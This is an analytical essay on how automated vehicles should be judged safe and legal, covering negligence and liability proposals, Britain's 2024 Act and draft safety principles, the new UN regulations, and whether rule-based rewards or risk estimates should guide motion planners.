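After a minor collision on a motorway, experience may suggest that the other driver will flee, but both drivers ought to pull over to the shoulder. Leaving at the next exit before stopping would be even better because it lowers the chance of a second crash, and people could in time come to think drivers ought to do this.

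Drivership means meeting society's broadly shared expectations about how people should drive, within the limits of physics and technology. An average car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, and the record is 86 feet. According to the paper, requiring a car to stop within 75 feet would be unfair, requiring 125 feet would be reasonable, and accepting 175 feet would be too lax.

The distinction between normative expectations (what people should do) and empirical ones (what they will do) clarifies the trust principle. A driver may rely on others to do what they should until there is evidence that they will do something else. Uber's software treated a normative expectation about where people should cross as a prediction of where they would cross.

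Drivership is harder to apply where people disagree. The paper opens with the death of Henry Bliss, whom a car hit in New York in 1899 while he was helping a companion off a streetcar. The city had no traffic code until 1903, so the driver violated none. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues raise the possibility that the driver was going too fast through the narrow gap between the streetcar and a parked truck, given that passengers might step down. They do not resolve the question, and their framework does not specify what speed would have been appropriate. For such cases, they propose using models of good driving, such as NIEON, the attentive simulated driver that Waymo uses as a benchmark.

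Drivership also helps determine which risks are acceptable in a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy. A risk can count as reasonable even if a severe collision results, provided the vehicle drove properly. Negligence law is similar, since a careful driver is not liable merely because somebody died. But the paper says it does not use "duty" or "reasonableness" in the legal sense, so satisfying Drivership does not rule out liability in court.

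### Judgement after the crash

A planner must choose a speed before anything has happened, using a programmed definition of "reasonable", while a jury decides whether that speed was reasonable months or years later, with the particular facts in front of it. The third Restatement leaves this question to juries wherever reasonable people could disagree, because "small changes in the facts" can greatly alter how much risk was foreseeable, according to a comment that Steenson quotes. The Supreme Court's remark in *Grand Trunk* applies to engineers as much as to legislators, because no specification can be complete if nobody can fix in advance what care will require in every case.

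Engineers can reasonably reply that human drivers face the same uncertainty and mostly cope. The jury is also supposed to judge the risk that was foreseeable at the time, so a sensible estimate of the risk by the vehicle is a defence even if it turned out badly. Appeal decisions such as *Leming* settle some questions for future cases, though D'Amato and colleagues concede that few violations reach an appeal court and that each ruling binds only one state.

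A jury may reasonably expect more care from a company that programs automated vehicles than from a human driver. A driver who misjudges a gap had perhaps a second to think, whereas the company has months to choose a speed for passing parked vans, can consult crash data, and applies its choice to thousands of vehicles.

A company might also write itself a lenient standard. D'Amato and colleagues promise that a properly designed planner will never plan to breach its duty of care while others behave "within the planner's definition of reasonable". The developer writes that definition, and a narrower definition makes the promise easier to keep. Waymo likewise helped develop both the concept of Drivership and the NIEON benchmark. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want the public and policymakers to help set the expectations, which would reduce the problem if outsiders had a real say.

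Courts aren't bound by a company's internal standard, so they provide a check on it. A document showing that engineers considered a lower speed near schools and rejected it to save a few seconds could be very damaging evidence. But this check applies only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and it works poorly if the company settles and its reasoning never becomes public.

### Who answers when nobody is driving

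Under traditional negligence law, a human driver can be at fault. The New Mexico instruction, which the court revised in October 2025, still refers to "a person having the right-of-way". When software drives, an injured person can sue the manufacturer over a defective product and may also have a claim against the company that runs the fleet.

A 2025 California decision suggests that a manufacturer can face trial for leaving out a safety feature that regulations don't require. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks*, a heavy truck without optional collision-avoidance technology crashed into a passenger vehicle. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) reports that the appeal court overturned a ruling for Daimler and let the plaintiffs take their defective and negligent design claims to a jury. The truck had a human driver, and the court did not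 decide that the design was defective.

A new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, which for driving software can mean an expensive dispute over its design.

To avoid that dispute, Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* that the law treat the software as a "Computer Driver" that can be negligent, and hold the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. A court would compare the car's behaviour with the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. As in an ordinary crash, the victim would have to prove only careless driving, without finding the flaw in the code. In their earlier paper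 *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they argue that this legal fiction would also keep liability law with the US states, which regulate drivers, rather than the federal government, which regulates equipment.

The proposal would also prevent a company from defending a careless act with good fleet statistics. Koopman and Widen argue elsewhere that an acceptably safe vehicle must avoid negligent driving as well as reduce total harm. Suppose a fleet causes half as many injuries per mile as human drivers, and one of its cars passes a school too fast and hits a child. The lower injury rate is a good reason to keep the fleet on the road, but under this proposal the manufacturer would still have to compensate the child, just as a human driver with a clean record would.

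## Britain's draft safety principles and the UN regulation

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes safety and legality separate conditions that an automated vehicle must meet before regulators can allow it on the road. A UN regulation due to take effect in early 2027 also has separate requirements for obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions.

### "Safely and legally"

Before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads, the Secretary of State for Transport must authorise it. The vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as travelling with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

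The definition of "legally" is looser than full compliance, because a vehicle that very occasionally breaks a rule can still meet it. But the test also requires the vehicle to be safe, which full compliance does not guarantee. The car in the earlier example that passes a school at 45 km/h, under a limit of 50, is not speeding, yet the Secretary of State could still refuse to authorise it on the grounds that it is unsafe.

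When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version may differ from the draft.

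### The ten draft principles

Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even during unexpected events;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions and keep safe margins;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions;
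6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

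Only Principle 1 is about complying with traffic rules, and most of the others are broadly worded standards. Principle 3 covers a child who may be behind a parked van. Principle 4 would have applied to a Waymo that detected floodwater that might be impassable and drove into it.

Principle 1 also covers more than the criminal law, because it includes the Highway Code. It makes rule-following part of the evidence for safety, although the Act already tests legality separately. A vehicle that often broke rules would therefore do badly on both safety and legality.

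### When the principles conflict

The draft does not rank the ten principles or explain what a vehicle should do when two of them conflict. Some conflicts are easy to foresee:

- **Obeying the rules and avoiding harm (1 and 3).** A vehicle may be able to avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid white line.
- **Obeying the rules and helping the emergency services (1 and 8).** An ambulance may be able to pass only if the vehicle mounts the pavement.
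- **Responding early and being predictable (3 and 5).** A vehicle that brakes for a hazard that the driver behind cannot see may surprise that driver.
- **Protecting occupants and protecting others (both in 6).** A swerve that spares a cyclist may put the passengers at greater risk.

The lack of a ranking matters more to a motion planner, which must choose within a fraction of a second, than to a minister, who can weigh the evidence over months. Every manufacturer will have to build some order of priority into its software, and the draft gives the Secretary of State no basis for preferring one order to another. By contrast, D'Amato and colleagues specify when a vehicle may break a traffic rule to avoid a collision, and Rule 2 of the COLREGs lets a ship depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The Act leaves room for a similar exception because it allows a low risk of infractions,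 and writing one into Principle 1 would have been fairly easy.

### Three standards and the collisions they excuse

The phrase "careful and competent" has a longer history in British policy. In their *Automated vehicles: joint report* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, described a consultation on three possible safety standards. They received 89 responses, of which 38 proposed variations or alternatives. The last column below follows from the wording of each standard:

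| Standard | Responses in favour | Collisions it excuses |
|---|---|---|
| A. As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | Those that such a driver would not have avoided either |
| B. As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 | Those that were somebody else's fault |
| C. Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 | Collisions of any kind, provided the total is low enough |

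If the ego vehicle holds its speed and hits the car that cuts in 8 metres ahead, it fails standard A, because a careful driver would have braked. Under standard C, the crash only adds one to the fleet's total.

The answer under standard B depends on how fault is defined. The ego vehicle is blameless if fault means breaking R_G1, the German safe-distance rule, but at fault under the geometric tests in nuPlan. If fault means negligence, standards A and B are nearly the same, because negligence means not being careful enough. One respondent, CertiCAV, suggested basing fault on a technical standard that a machine can check instead of on existing law. That would make standard B easier to apply, but it would also excuse any collision that the technical standard did not cover.

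Standard C has a different weakness, which is that the average driver is calculated from everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. The Law Commissions point out that a low standard would accept occasional collisions as bad as those that drunk drivers cause, even though the state prosecutes people who drive like that.

Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance, and that 30 involve drivers who were drunk, drugged, unlicensed or disqualified. An automated fleet that causes 95 deaths over the same distance passes standard C. It would fail if compared only with the remaining drivers, who cause 70. The Law Commissions mention this narrower comparison as one option for ministers.

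A fleet could also do well on the overall total while shifting risk onto one group, such as cyclists, which Principle 6 is meant to prevent. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants.

The best argument for standard C is that if automated vehicles are even 5% safer than human drivers, every year of delay means deaths that they could have prevented. The technology may also improve faster once it is in use. Supporters of standard A replied that the public will expect a machine to be more than slightly better than the average driver.

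The Law Commissions considered this a political choice and left it to ministers. The Act then made standard A the minimum for the vehicles and added the aim of making British roads safer overall, which resembles standard C.

### Objections to "careful and competent"

The Act allows a standard higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, but the draft sets it at "equivalent". When the Department for Transport called for evidence in 2025, some respondents objected that this was too low given what the vehicles can do, and likely to reduce public acceptance. Others argued that a higher standard would delay deployment, and industry respondents said nobody had defined one or could measure it. One respondent warned that if automated vehicles drove too cautiously, the people around them might drive more aggressively.

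The department sided with the industry, partly because a higher standard would add to the international requirements. It also cites research by Waymo, which found that the company's vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States than human drivers would have had. The department acknowledges that this research compares Waymo with the average driver. The finding is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles would meet standard C, but it doesn't directly show that they meet standard A.

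For standard A, the department relies on behaviour instead, reasoning that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. British driving-test officials have already adapted their examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a reference driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

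An examiner can easily notice a car that doesn't slow down beside a school, even if it stays within the speed limit. But a driving test is very unlikely to reveal a failure as rare as the one that led a Cruise robotaxi to drag a pedestrian in San Francisco. Judging behaviour therefore works best alongside data on the harm the fleet causes.

Under Principle 10, the human data in any such comparison should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. That rules out a flattering comparison with drunk drivers. The principle does not settle the main dispute over the Santa Monica crash, which was whether the comparison should begin when the child appears or earlier, as the vehicle approaches.

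### Why there is no numerical target

The Law Commissions had recommended a measurable standard that included a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain. Respondents have suggested many figures. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties, and Bryan Reimer of MIT proposed starting at 5 to 10% and raising the target over time.

The Department for Transport declined to set a number. No self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Britain, so there is too little data for a statistically significant result in the short to medium term. If human drivers had one injury collision per million miles (an invented figure), a fleet that was no safer would still have a 37% chance of completing its first million miles without one, and a 5% chance of completing three million. Deaths are much rarer than injury collisions. The Law Commissions cite RAND Corporation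 research which found that it may take billions of miles to show a statistically significant difference in safety.

The department also considers the available benchmarks unreliable. Safety varies between types of road, official statistics may not capture every kind of collision, and some police forces have had problems recording them. Finally, collision figures come too late for authorisation, because the Secretary of State must decide before the vehicle has driven enough to produce any.

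These reasons are convincing for authorisation but weaker for the period after deployment. The Law Commissions expected the standard to have its main effect in that period, when a regulator could use it to reassure the public or to take vehicles off the road. The Secretary of State must already report every year on how the fleet is performing. Injuries are common enough to compare much sooner than deaths, as Waymo's results from 56.7 million miles show, and the department concedes that the gaps in police records mainly affect local comparisons. A target that applied only after a fleet had driven, say, 50 million miles would avoid most of the objections. Without a target, ministers will have to decide each year what counts as good enough after they have seen the results.

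### Two UN instruments and a disputed date

A vehicle also needs type approval, a technical check of its design, before Britain authorises it to drive itself. The department plans to use new UN rules for this check. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two parallel texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

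Accounts differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in "roughly one month", while the British consultation expected early 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, supports the British date. It still calls the regulation a draft, and the treaty's members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would enter into force when that period ends, at about the end of January 2027.

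The global regulation has no single starting date because each country begins its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so notifies the forum of the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

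### Traffic rules, collisions and unreasonable risk

The wording of the global regulation is clearest in the draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quotes the main provisions:

- **General standard (section 3.1).** The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".
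- **Collisions (4.1.2.1).** Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions".
- **Traffic rules (4.1.2.6).** It "shall comply with traffic rules" under the relevant law where it operates.
- **After a collision (4.1.3.2).** Its duties include "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent".

If a collision is unavoidable, the system must also try to reduce its severity, according to Sidley. A proposal in May to amend the draft, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), did not change any of these paragraphs. Regulation 185 addresses the same subjects. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, another law firm's summary, reports that a system must respond appropriately in normal, critical and failure situations, comply with traffic rules, avoid collisions and create no unreasonable risk.

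Obeying the traffic rules is therefore only one of several requirements. The duty to stay put after a collision also goes beyond most of the rules engineers have formalized. That duty might have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Cruise's software detected a collision but misclassified it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in much of the United States it may be some time before anyone arrives to direct the vehicle.

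The ban on causing collisions is harder to apply, mainly because it is unclear what counts as causing one. The NTSB spread responsibility for the Tempe crash widely, and its findings could support either answer to whether the software's driving "caused" Elaine Herzberg's death. The Alliance calls the ban unachievable, given hidden hazards, other people's unpredictable behaviour and the laws of physics. That seems overstated, since a vehicle rear-ended at a red light has not caused the crash.

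The Alliance would rather base all the requirements on unreasonable risk, a concept the regulation already includes. Manufacturers must present a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. This requirement comes closer to a measure of risk than anything in a traffic code, and it can cover a hazard that no rule describes. But Sidley notes that the regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. Regulation 157 has a formula that shows which collisions a lane-keeping system must avoid when a car cuts in. Under the new rules, the manufacturer must instead argue that its system responds well enough, and an authority must assess the argument. The forum chose this approach deliberately. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case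 and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests.

The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. Proposed guidance, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and could compare their system with a model driver, judge the system's behaviour, or do both. One company might therefore test how fast its vehicle reacts to a child, while another tests whether its vehicle slows down near a school.

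Both the industry and its critics dislike this vagueness. The Alliance wants measurable criteria for specific scenarios instead of the comparison with human drivers. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, accepts the comparison as a foundation but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. Independent review is the stronger proposal because a reviewer can also ask about scenarios the manufacturer left out, while better criteria would help with those somebody has thought of.

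The regulation also limits how cautious a vehicle may be by forbidding it to disrupt traffic unreasonably. In April, Britain proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), clarifying that other drivers may have to adjust their speed in normal traffic, for instance when a vehicle joins from a slip road or slows for a signal. Slowing to 15 mph for one block beside a school should be acceptable for the same reason, though it is not among the examples.

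Amendments may close some of these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's working group plans at least two rounds for both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

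## Can a rule-based reward replace a measure of risk?

An official can check separately whether a vehicle is safe and whether it is legal, as the British Act requires. A learning system maximizes a single number, so its designer has to decide what goes into that number. Traffic rules are convenient for this because they are public and software can check them without estimating anyone's chance of being hurt. But a reward based only on violations gives all compliant driving the same score.

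### Equal rewards for unequal risks

Suppose the reward at each moment is

r = −(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ)

where vᵢ is the size of the violation of rule i, which is zero when the vehicle complies, and wᵢ is the weight of that rule. A policy is what the system learns, namely which action to take in each situation. A policy that never breaks a rule receives 0 at every moment, so its total is also 0. All fully compliant policies therefore tie for the best possible score, whatever their risks. Adding rules shrinks the group of compliant policies but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

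Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car on a street with a 25 mph limit. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop:

| Speed | Violations | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact | Distance driven in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0 | 13.4 m | 16.5 mph | 671 m |
| 20 mph | 0 | 9.5 m | No impact | 536 m |
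| 15 mph | 0 | 6.2 m | No impact | 402 m |

Most rewards, like the one in the motorway experiment with R_G1, also include a bonus for progress, which breaks the tie in favour of the fastest car. At one point per metre, a minute of driving earns 671 points at 25 mph and 402 at 15 mph. The faster car loses some points if a crash ends the run, but rarely enough to remove its lead. Even if every crash erased all the points from that minute, the faster car would still earn more on average unless it crashed in over 40% of runs.

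### Rewarding a larger margin

Rewarding robustness breaks the tie in favour of the slower car instead, because a car has a 10 mph margin below the limit when driving at 15 mph, and none at 25 mph. But this reward favours slowing down just as much on an empty street, and it is highest for a parked car.

A margin can even shrink as the danger falls. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) measure lane-keeping by the distance from the car's outer edge to the lane boundary, in a lane 4 metres wide. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of that lane has a margin of 1 metre. If parked vans line the right-hand side, moving half a metre to the left gives more room to anyone who steps out between them but halves the margin.

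A designer could weight the margins differently in different places, such as by giving the speed margin more weight beside a school. But choosing the weights would require estimating how dangerous each place is, and the rules were meant to replace that estimate.

### A top-ranked rule against collisions

Another fix is to add a rule against collisions and rank it above the others. Halder and colleagues' planner ranks 12 rules and puts avoiding collisions second, behind only limits on the car's speed and steering angle. Later rules cover safe distance, lane-keeping, priority, speed limits, traffic flow and keeping to a schedule.

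The planner compares trajectories lexicographically, which means that a lower-ranked rule matters only when two trajectories tie on every higher one. To do this with a single number, it sorts the violations of each rule into levels and multiplies them by widely spaced factors. In a simple example with three rules, a broken-down car blocks the lane:

cost = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation

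Collision is 0 or 1, lack of progress runs from 0 to 6, and lane violation from 0 to 3. Swerving around the obstacle and returning to the lane gets a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. Staying in the lane without a collision gets 20 because the car makes little progress, and hitting the obstacle gets 48. Lack of progress and lane violation together add at most 27 to the penalty, so no amount of progress can offset a collision.

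This ranking addresses the risk that R_G1 leaves uncovered after a cut-in. R_G1 is one of the 12 rules and has a two-second exemption, but the collision rule still applies during that time. The planner looks three seconds ahead, so it would reject a trajectory that hits the merging car after 1.6 seconds.

The collision rule covers only collisions that the planner predicts, and the planner assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It therefore expects a child standing at the kerb to stay there. The car satisfies the collision rule whether it passes the child at 15 mph or 25 mph, and the rules on traffic flow and schedule may favour the higher speed. Halder and colleagues' test includes a driver who appears to be waiting and then cuts in abruptly, which forces the car to brake hard.

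The rule also treats all collisions alike. If every available trajectory hits someone, the planner chooses between them using the lower-ranked rules, none of which measures how hard the impact would be. Halder and colleagues note that finer levels are possible. Their planner is also a fallback, used when another planner has found no fully compliant trajectory, so it has little need to rank compliant ones.

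In reinforcement learning, a rule against collisions usually takes the form of a penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the R_G1 experiment, compared 12 reward designs in a simulated town with cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians. The simplest gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On test routes, cars trained with it averaged 0.45 km/h and travelled 1.5 metres. They seldom hit anything and never reached a destination. Under this reward, a car that stays parked scores the same as one that completes its trip without a collision, and staying parked is much easier to learn.

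### Formalizing the duty not to endanger anyone

A designer could instead turn an open norm into a formula, but the formula then has to define danger. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) train a simulated motorway driver with a reward machine, a small automaton that gives rewards as it moves between states. Temporal-logic formulas trigger these moves. The driver should avoid collisions, go fast and prefer the right-hand lane. The formula for danger is true when one of the four nearest cars ahead is too close.

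That definition is sensible on a simulated motorway with only cars. For a car passing a row of parked vans, the formula would be false at both 15 and 25 mph, so a reward for speed would again favour the faster car.

The duty in the *Convention on Road Traffic* to be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction looks easier to formalize. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it becomes

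0.5v + v²/16 ≤ d

where d is the distance to the nearest place where somebody could appear. If d is 10 metres, the car may drive at up to 20.7 mph. If the next gap between parked vans is 3 metres ahead, the maximum is 9 mph, and at 1 metre it is less than 4 mph. A car that applied the formula to every gap would crawl down most city streets. The legal text avoids this with the word "foreseeable", but software can apply that word only by estimating how likely someone is to step out of a particular gap.

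The formula could include a risk estimate, as in "the risk is always at or below 0.006". In the earlier invented example of two streets, driving past the school at 45 km/h has a risk of 0.0102 and breaks this rule. Slowing to 30 km/h halves the risk to 0.0051 and complies. On the empty street, both speeds comply. All compliant policies still get the same reward, but their risks can't differ by more than 0.006. This is an improvement, although checking the rule requires the same probabilities and severities as measuring risk.

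### Rules as limits, risk as the objective

The most promising repair gives the rules and the risk estimate different jobs. The rules determine which trajectories the vehicle may consider, and the planner chooses the one that minimizes

R + cT

where R is the risk, T is the travel time and c is the cost of each second of delay. Mobileye's design has a similar structure, with RSS as the limit, and the ship experiment showed that hard limits can secure compliance far more reliably than penalties.

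This is much like weighing burden against risk in negligence law. In the example there, slowing from 45 to 30 km/h reduced the risk by 0.0051 beside the school and by 0.0001 on the empty street, while the burden of the delay was 0.001. A planner using these figures would also slow down only beside the school. Both speeds are legal on both streets, so the difference in its choice comes from the risk term.

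The limits need an exception for emergencies, because staying in lane can cause a collision. Halder and colleagues' ranking provides one by putting collision avoidance above lane-keeping. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues haven't yet added hard limits to their reward machines, but they suggest forbidding acceleration whenever the danger formula is true.

Somebody also has to choose the severities and the weight given to delay. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, propose that government bodies define "ethical goal functions" with input from citizens, which could differ between regions and change over time. Publishing the values would make a risk-based planner more accountable. But the manufacturer would still choose the probabilities, and could make a fast approach look acceptable by assuming that children rarely run out.

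### Estimating the risk of a plan

To plan on risk directly, software predicts a range of possible movements for each road user, calculates the probability that each candidate trajectory will lead to a collision, and multiplies it by the expected severity. Older methods estimate the probability either that two objects will overlap at a given moment or that they will collide at any time within a period. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that some of these methods are slow because they sample many possible futures, and that the methods rely on simplified scenes and have not been tested on large driving datasets.

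Their own system, RiskMonitor, works with planners that turn camera images directly into a trajectory. A small neural network uses the planner's internal data about the scene and the paths it predicts for other road users to estimate the probability that the plan will lead to a collision within three seconds. In training, a plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within a metre of another road user's recorded position. By that definition, between 7 and 8% of the plans from four planners counted as collisions.

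Xiong and colleagues compared RiskMonitor with a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path. The rule gives a score of zero to every plan without a predicted overlap, including 39 to 55% of the plans that lead to a collision. RiskMonitor can rank those plans, but the rule can't, just as a rule-based reward can't rank compliant policies. When both were set to catch 70% of the collisions, 37 to 43% of RiskMonitor's alarms were correct, compared with 11 to 19% of the rule's.

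The researchers also tested the simple rule and RiskMonitor in a simulator of dangerous encounters, using one of the planners. The car collided in 63.9% of runs with the planner alone, 33.3% when the rule triggered braking, and 23.7% when RiskMonitor did. The rule therefore achieved most of RiskMonitor's reduction in collisions. Every scenario in the simulator is dangerous, so the test doesn't measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

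That drawback would be serious in ordinary traffic. On the recorded drives, a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes still missed about half of the collision episodes. Between 11 and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor rated most of the plans in these cases as riskier than normal driving, which suggests the rest of the scene contains some clues. RiskMonitor estimates only the probability of a collision, because its definition of a collision ignores speed.

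### Judging danger from images

Huang and colleagues' own design, DriveVLM-RL, estimates danger with models that process images and text. One model compares an overhead view with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. If a detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal in the camera image, a larger model also describes the risk in words. The software converts the results into a safety score from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by a maximum speed to get a target speed. The reward falls as the car's speed moves away from the target.

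Suppose the maximum is 25 mph and the score beside a group of children is 0.6, which gives a target of 15 mph. The part of the reward that depends on speed is then 1 at 15 mph and 0.6 at 25 mph. On an empty street with a score of 1, these values are reversed. The reward can therefore favor different lawful speeds in different situations. But an image's resemblance to a sentence doesn't measure the probability or severity of a collision, and a child hidden behind a van would not trigger the detector.

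Huang and colleagues tested each design on 10 routes, after three separate training runs. The table shows five of the 12 designs:

| Reward design | Collisions per test episode | Collision speed (km/h) | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC (collision penalty only) | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Chen-SAC (several weighted terms) | 0.50 | 16.04 | 50% |
| ASAP-PPO (progress and overtaking) | 0.67 | 7.07 | 0% |
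| VLM-RL (fixed sentences only) | 0.10 | 10.09 | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 1.75 | 57% |

VLM-RL had half as many collisions as DriveVLM-RL, but at nearly six times the speed. It would score better than DriveVLM-RL under a reward that only counted collisions, but probably worse under a measure of risk, since the energy of an impact grows with the square of its speed.

However, the 1.75 km/h figure is unreliable. Its standard deviation across the three training runs is 3.02, which is possible only if two runs had collision speeds of about zero and the third had one of about 5 km/h.

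The training results for ASAP-PPO are even easier to misread. It collided in about 40% of episodes (a rate of 0.403), with a reported collision speed of 0.04 km/h. Huang and colleagues interpret this as frequent contact at very low speed. But according to the note to their table, the training speed is an average over every step, and steps without a collision count as zero. In testing, where the average covers only actual collisions, the speed was 7.07 km/h. So harm can be hard to measure even in a simulator that records every crash.

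The researchers also removed the collision penalties to find out whether the image-based reward alone could teach safe driving. During training, the DriveVLM-RL cars hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists an average of 476 times, compared with 556 and 608 for two other designs. The reward seems to have helped a little, but the DriveVLM-RL total varied so much between runs that the advantage is uncertain.

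### Rare crashes and exploitable errors

A vehicle can measure its speed but can only estimate its risk. Deaths are too rare to provide an early check on that estimate, as the British debate over a numerical target showed. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles and note that nobody yet knows how well minor crashes predict deaths. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a faulty update could also cause a cluster of severe crashes with no sign of it in past data.

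Optimization makes the errors worse. Suppose a planner compares 15 trajectories that are all equally dangerous, and its risk estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 30%. It will choose the trajectory with the lowest estimate, which will on average be about 50% too low. A learning system has far more chances to find such errors, because it tries millions of actions and repeats whatever scores well. If the risk model's training data includes no children emerging from behind vans, driving fast past vans will appear to save time with little added risk.

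RiskMonitor's results don't show whether its risk estimates would stay accurate if planners were trained against them, because the planners it monitored were not. Rules can have loopholes too, but checking a car's speed against the limit remains just as accurate when its planner is trained to obey that limit. This is a strong reason to keep specific rules as limits even when breaking them would lower the estimated risk.

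### Risk moved onto other people

The formula for risk adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Suppose a manoeuvre lowers the passengers' risk from 0.010 to 0.002 and raises a cyclist's from 0.001 to 0.006. The total falls from 0.011 to 0.008, so a planner that minimizes the total will choose the manoeuvre even though it multiplies the cyclist's risk by six.

Koopman and Widen object to judging whole fleets by such totals. They imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They argue that the public would probably reject that result and would be especially unlikely to accept added risk to vulnerable groups. When a vehicle can't avoid a crash, they suggest letting it try to reduce the harm, as long as it doesn't endanger anyone who was not already in danger.

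A total can also hide negligent acts. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolls through a stop sign. Under the liability rule they propose, good fleet statistics would not excuse any of these acts.

However, they want automated vehicles to do better than humans on both at-fault crashes and all crashes. A fleet might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being at fault, and an at-fault score would leave out those crashes.

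These objections rule out total risk as the only test, but they don't favour a reward that ignores risk. A planner that treats traffic rules as limits would already stop at the sign, and a designer could add a cap on the risk to each group of road users. Unlike the duty to stop, the cap would depend on uncertain estimates.

### Predictability

Rules also help other people predict what a vehicle will do. A car that minimized its own estimate of risk might stop at a green light because a driver on the side road looked inattentive, or drive through a red one because its sensors showed an empty junction. Nobody outside the car could see the estimate that led to either decision.

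Risk estimates also rely on traffic rules. Software can predict that a car on a side road will stop because most drivers obey stop signs. If many vehicles broke rules whenever they calculated that doing so was better, they would all become harder to predict. A planner that evaluates one trajectory at a time doesn't account for this loss of predictability.

Following the rules doesn't guarantee that a car is predictable. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggests that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. A car that stops exactly where the law requires can surprise a driver who is used to people rolling through.

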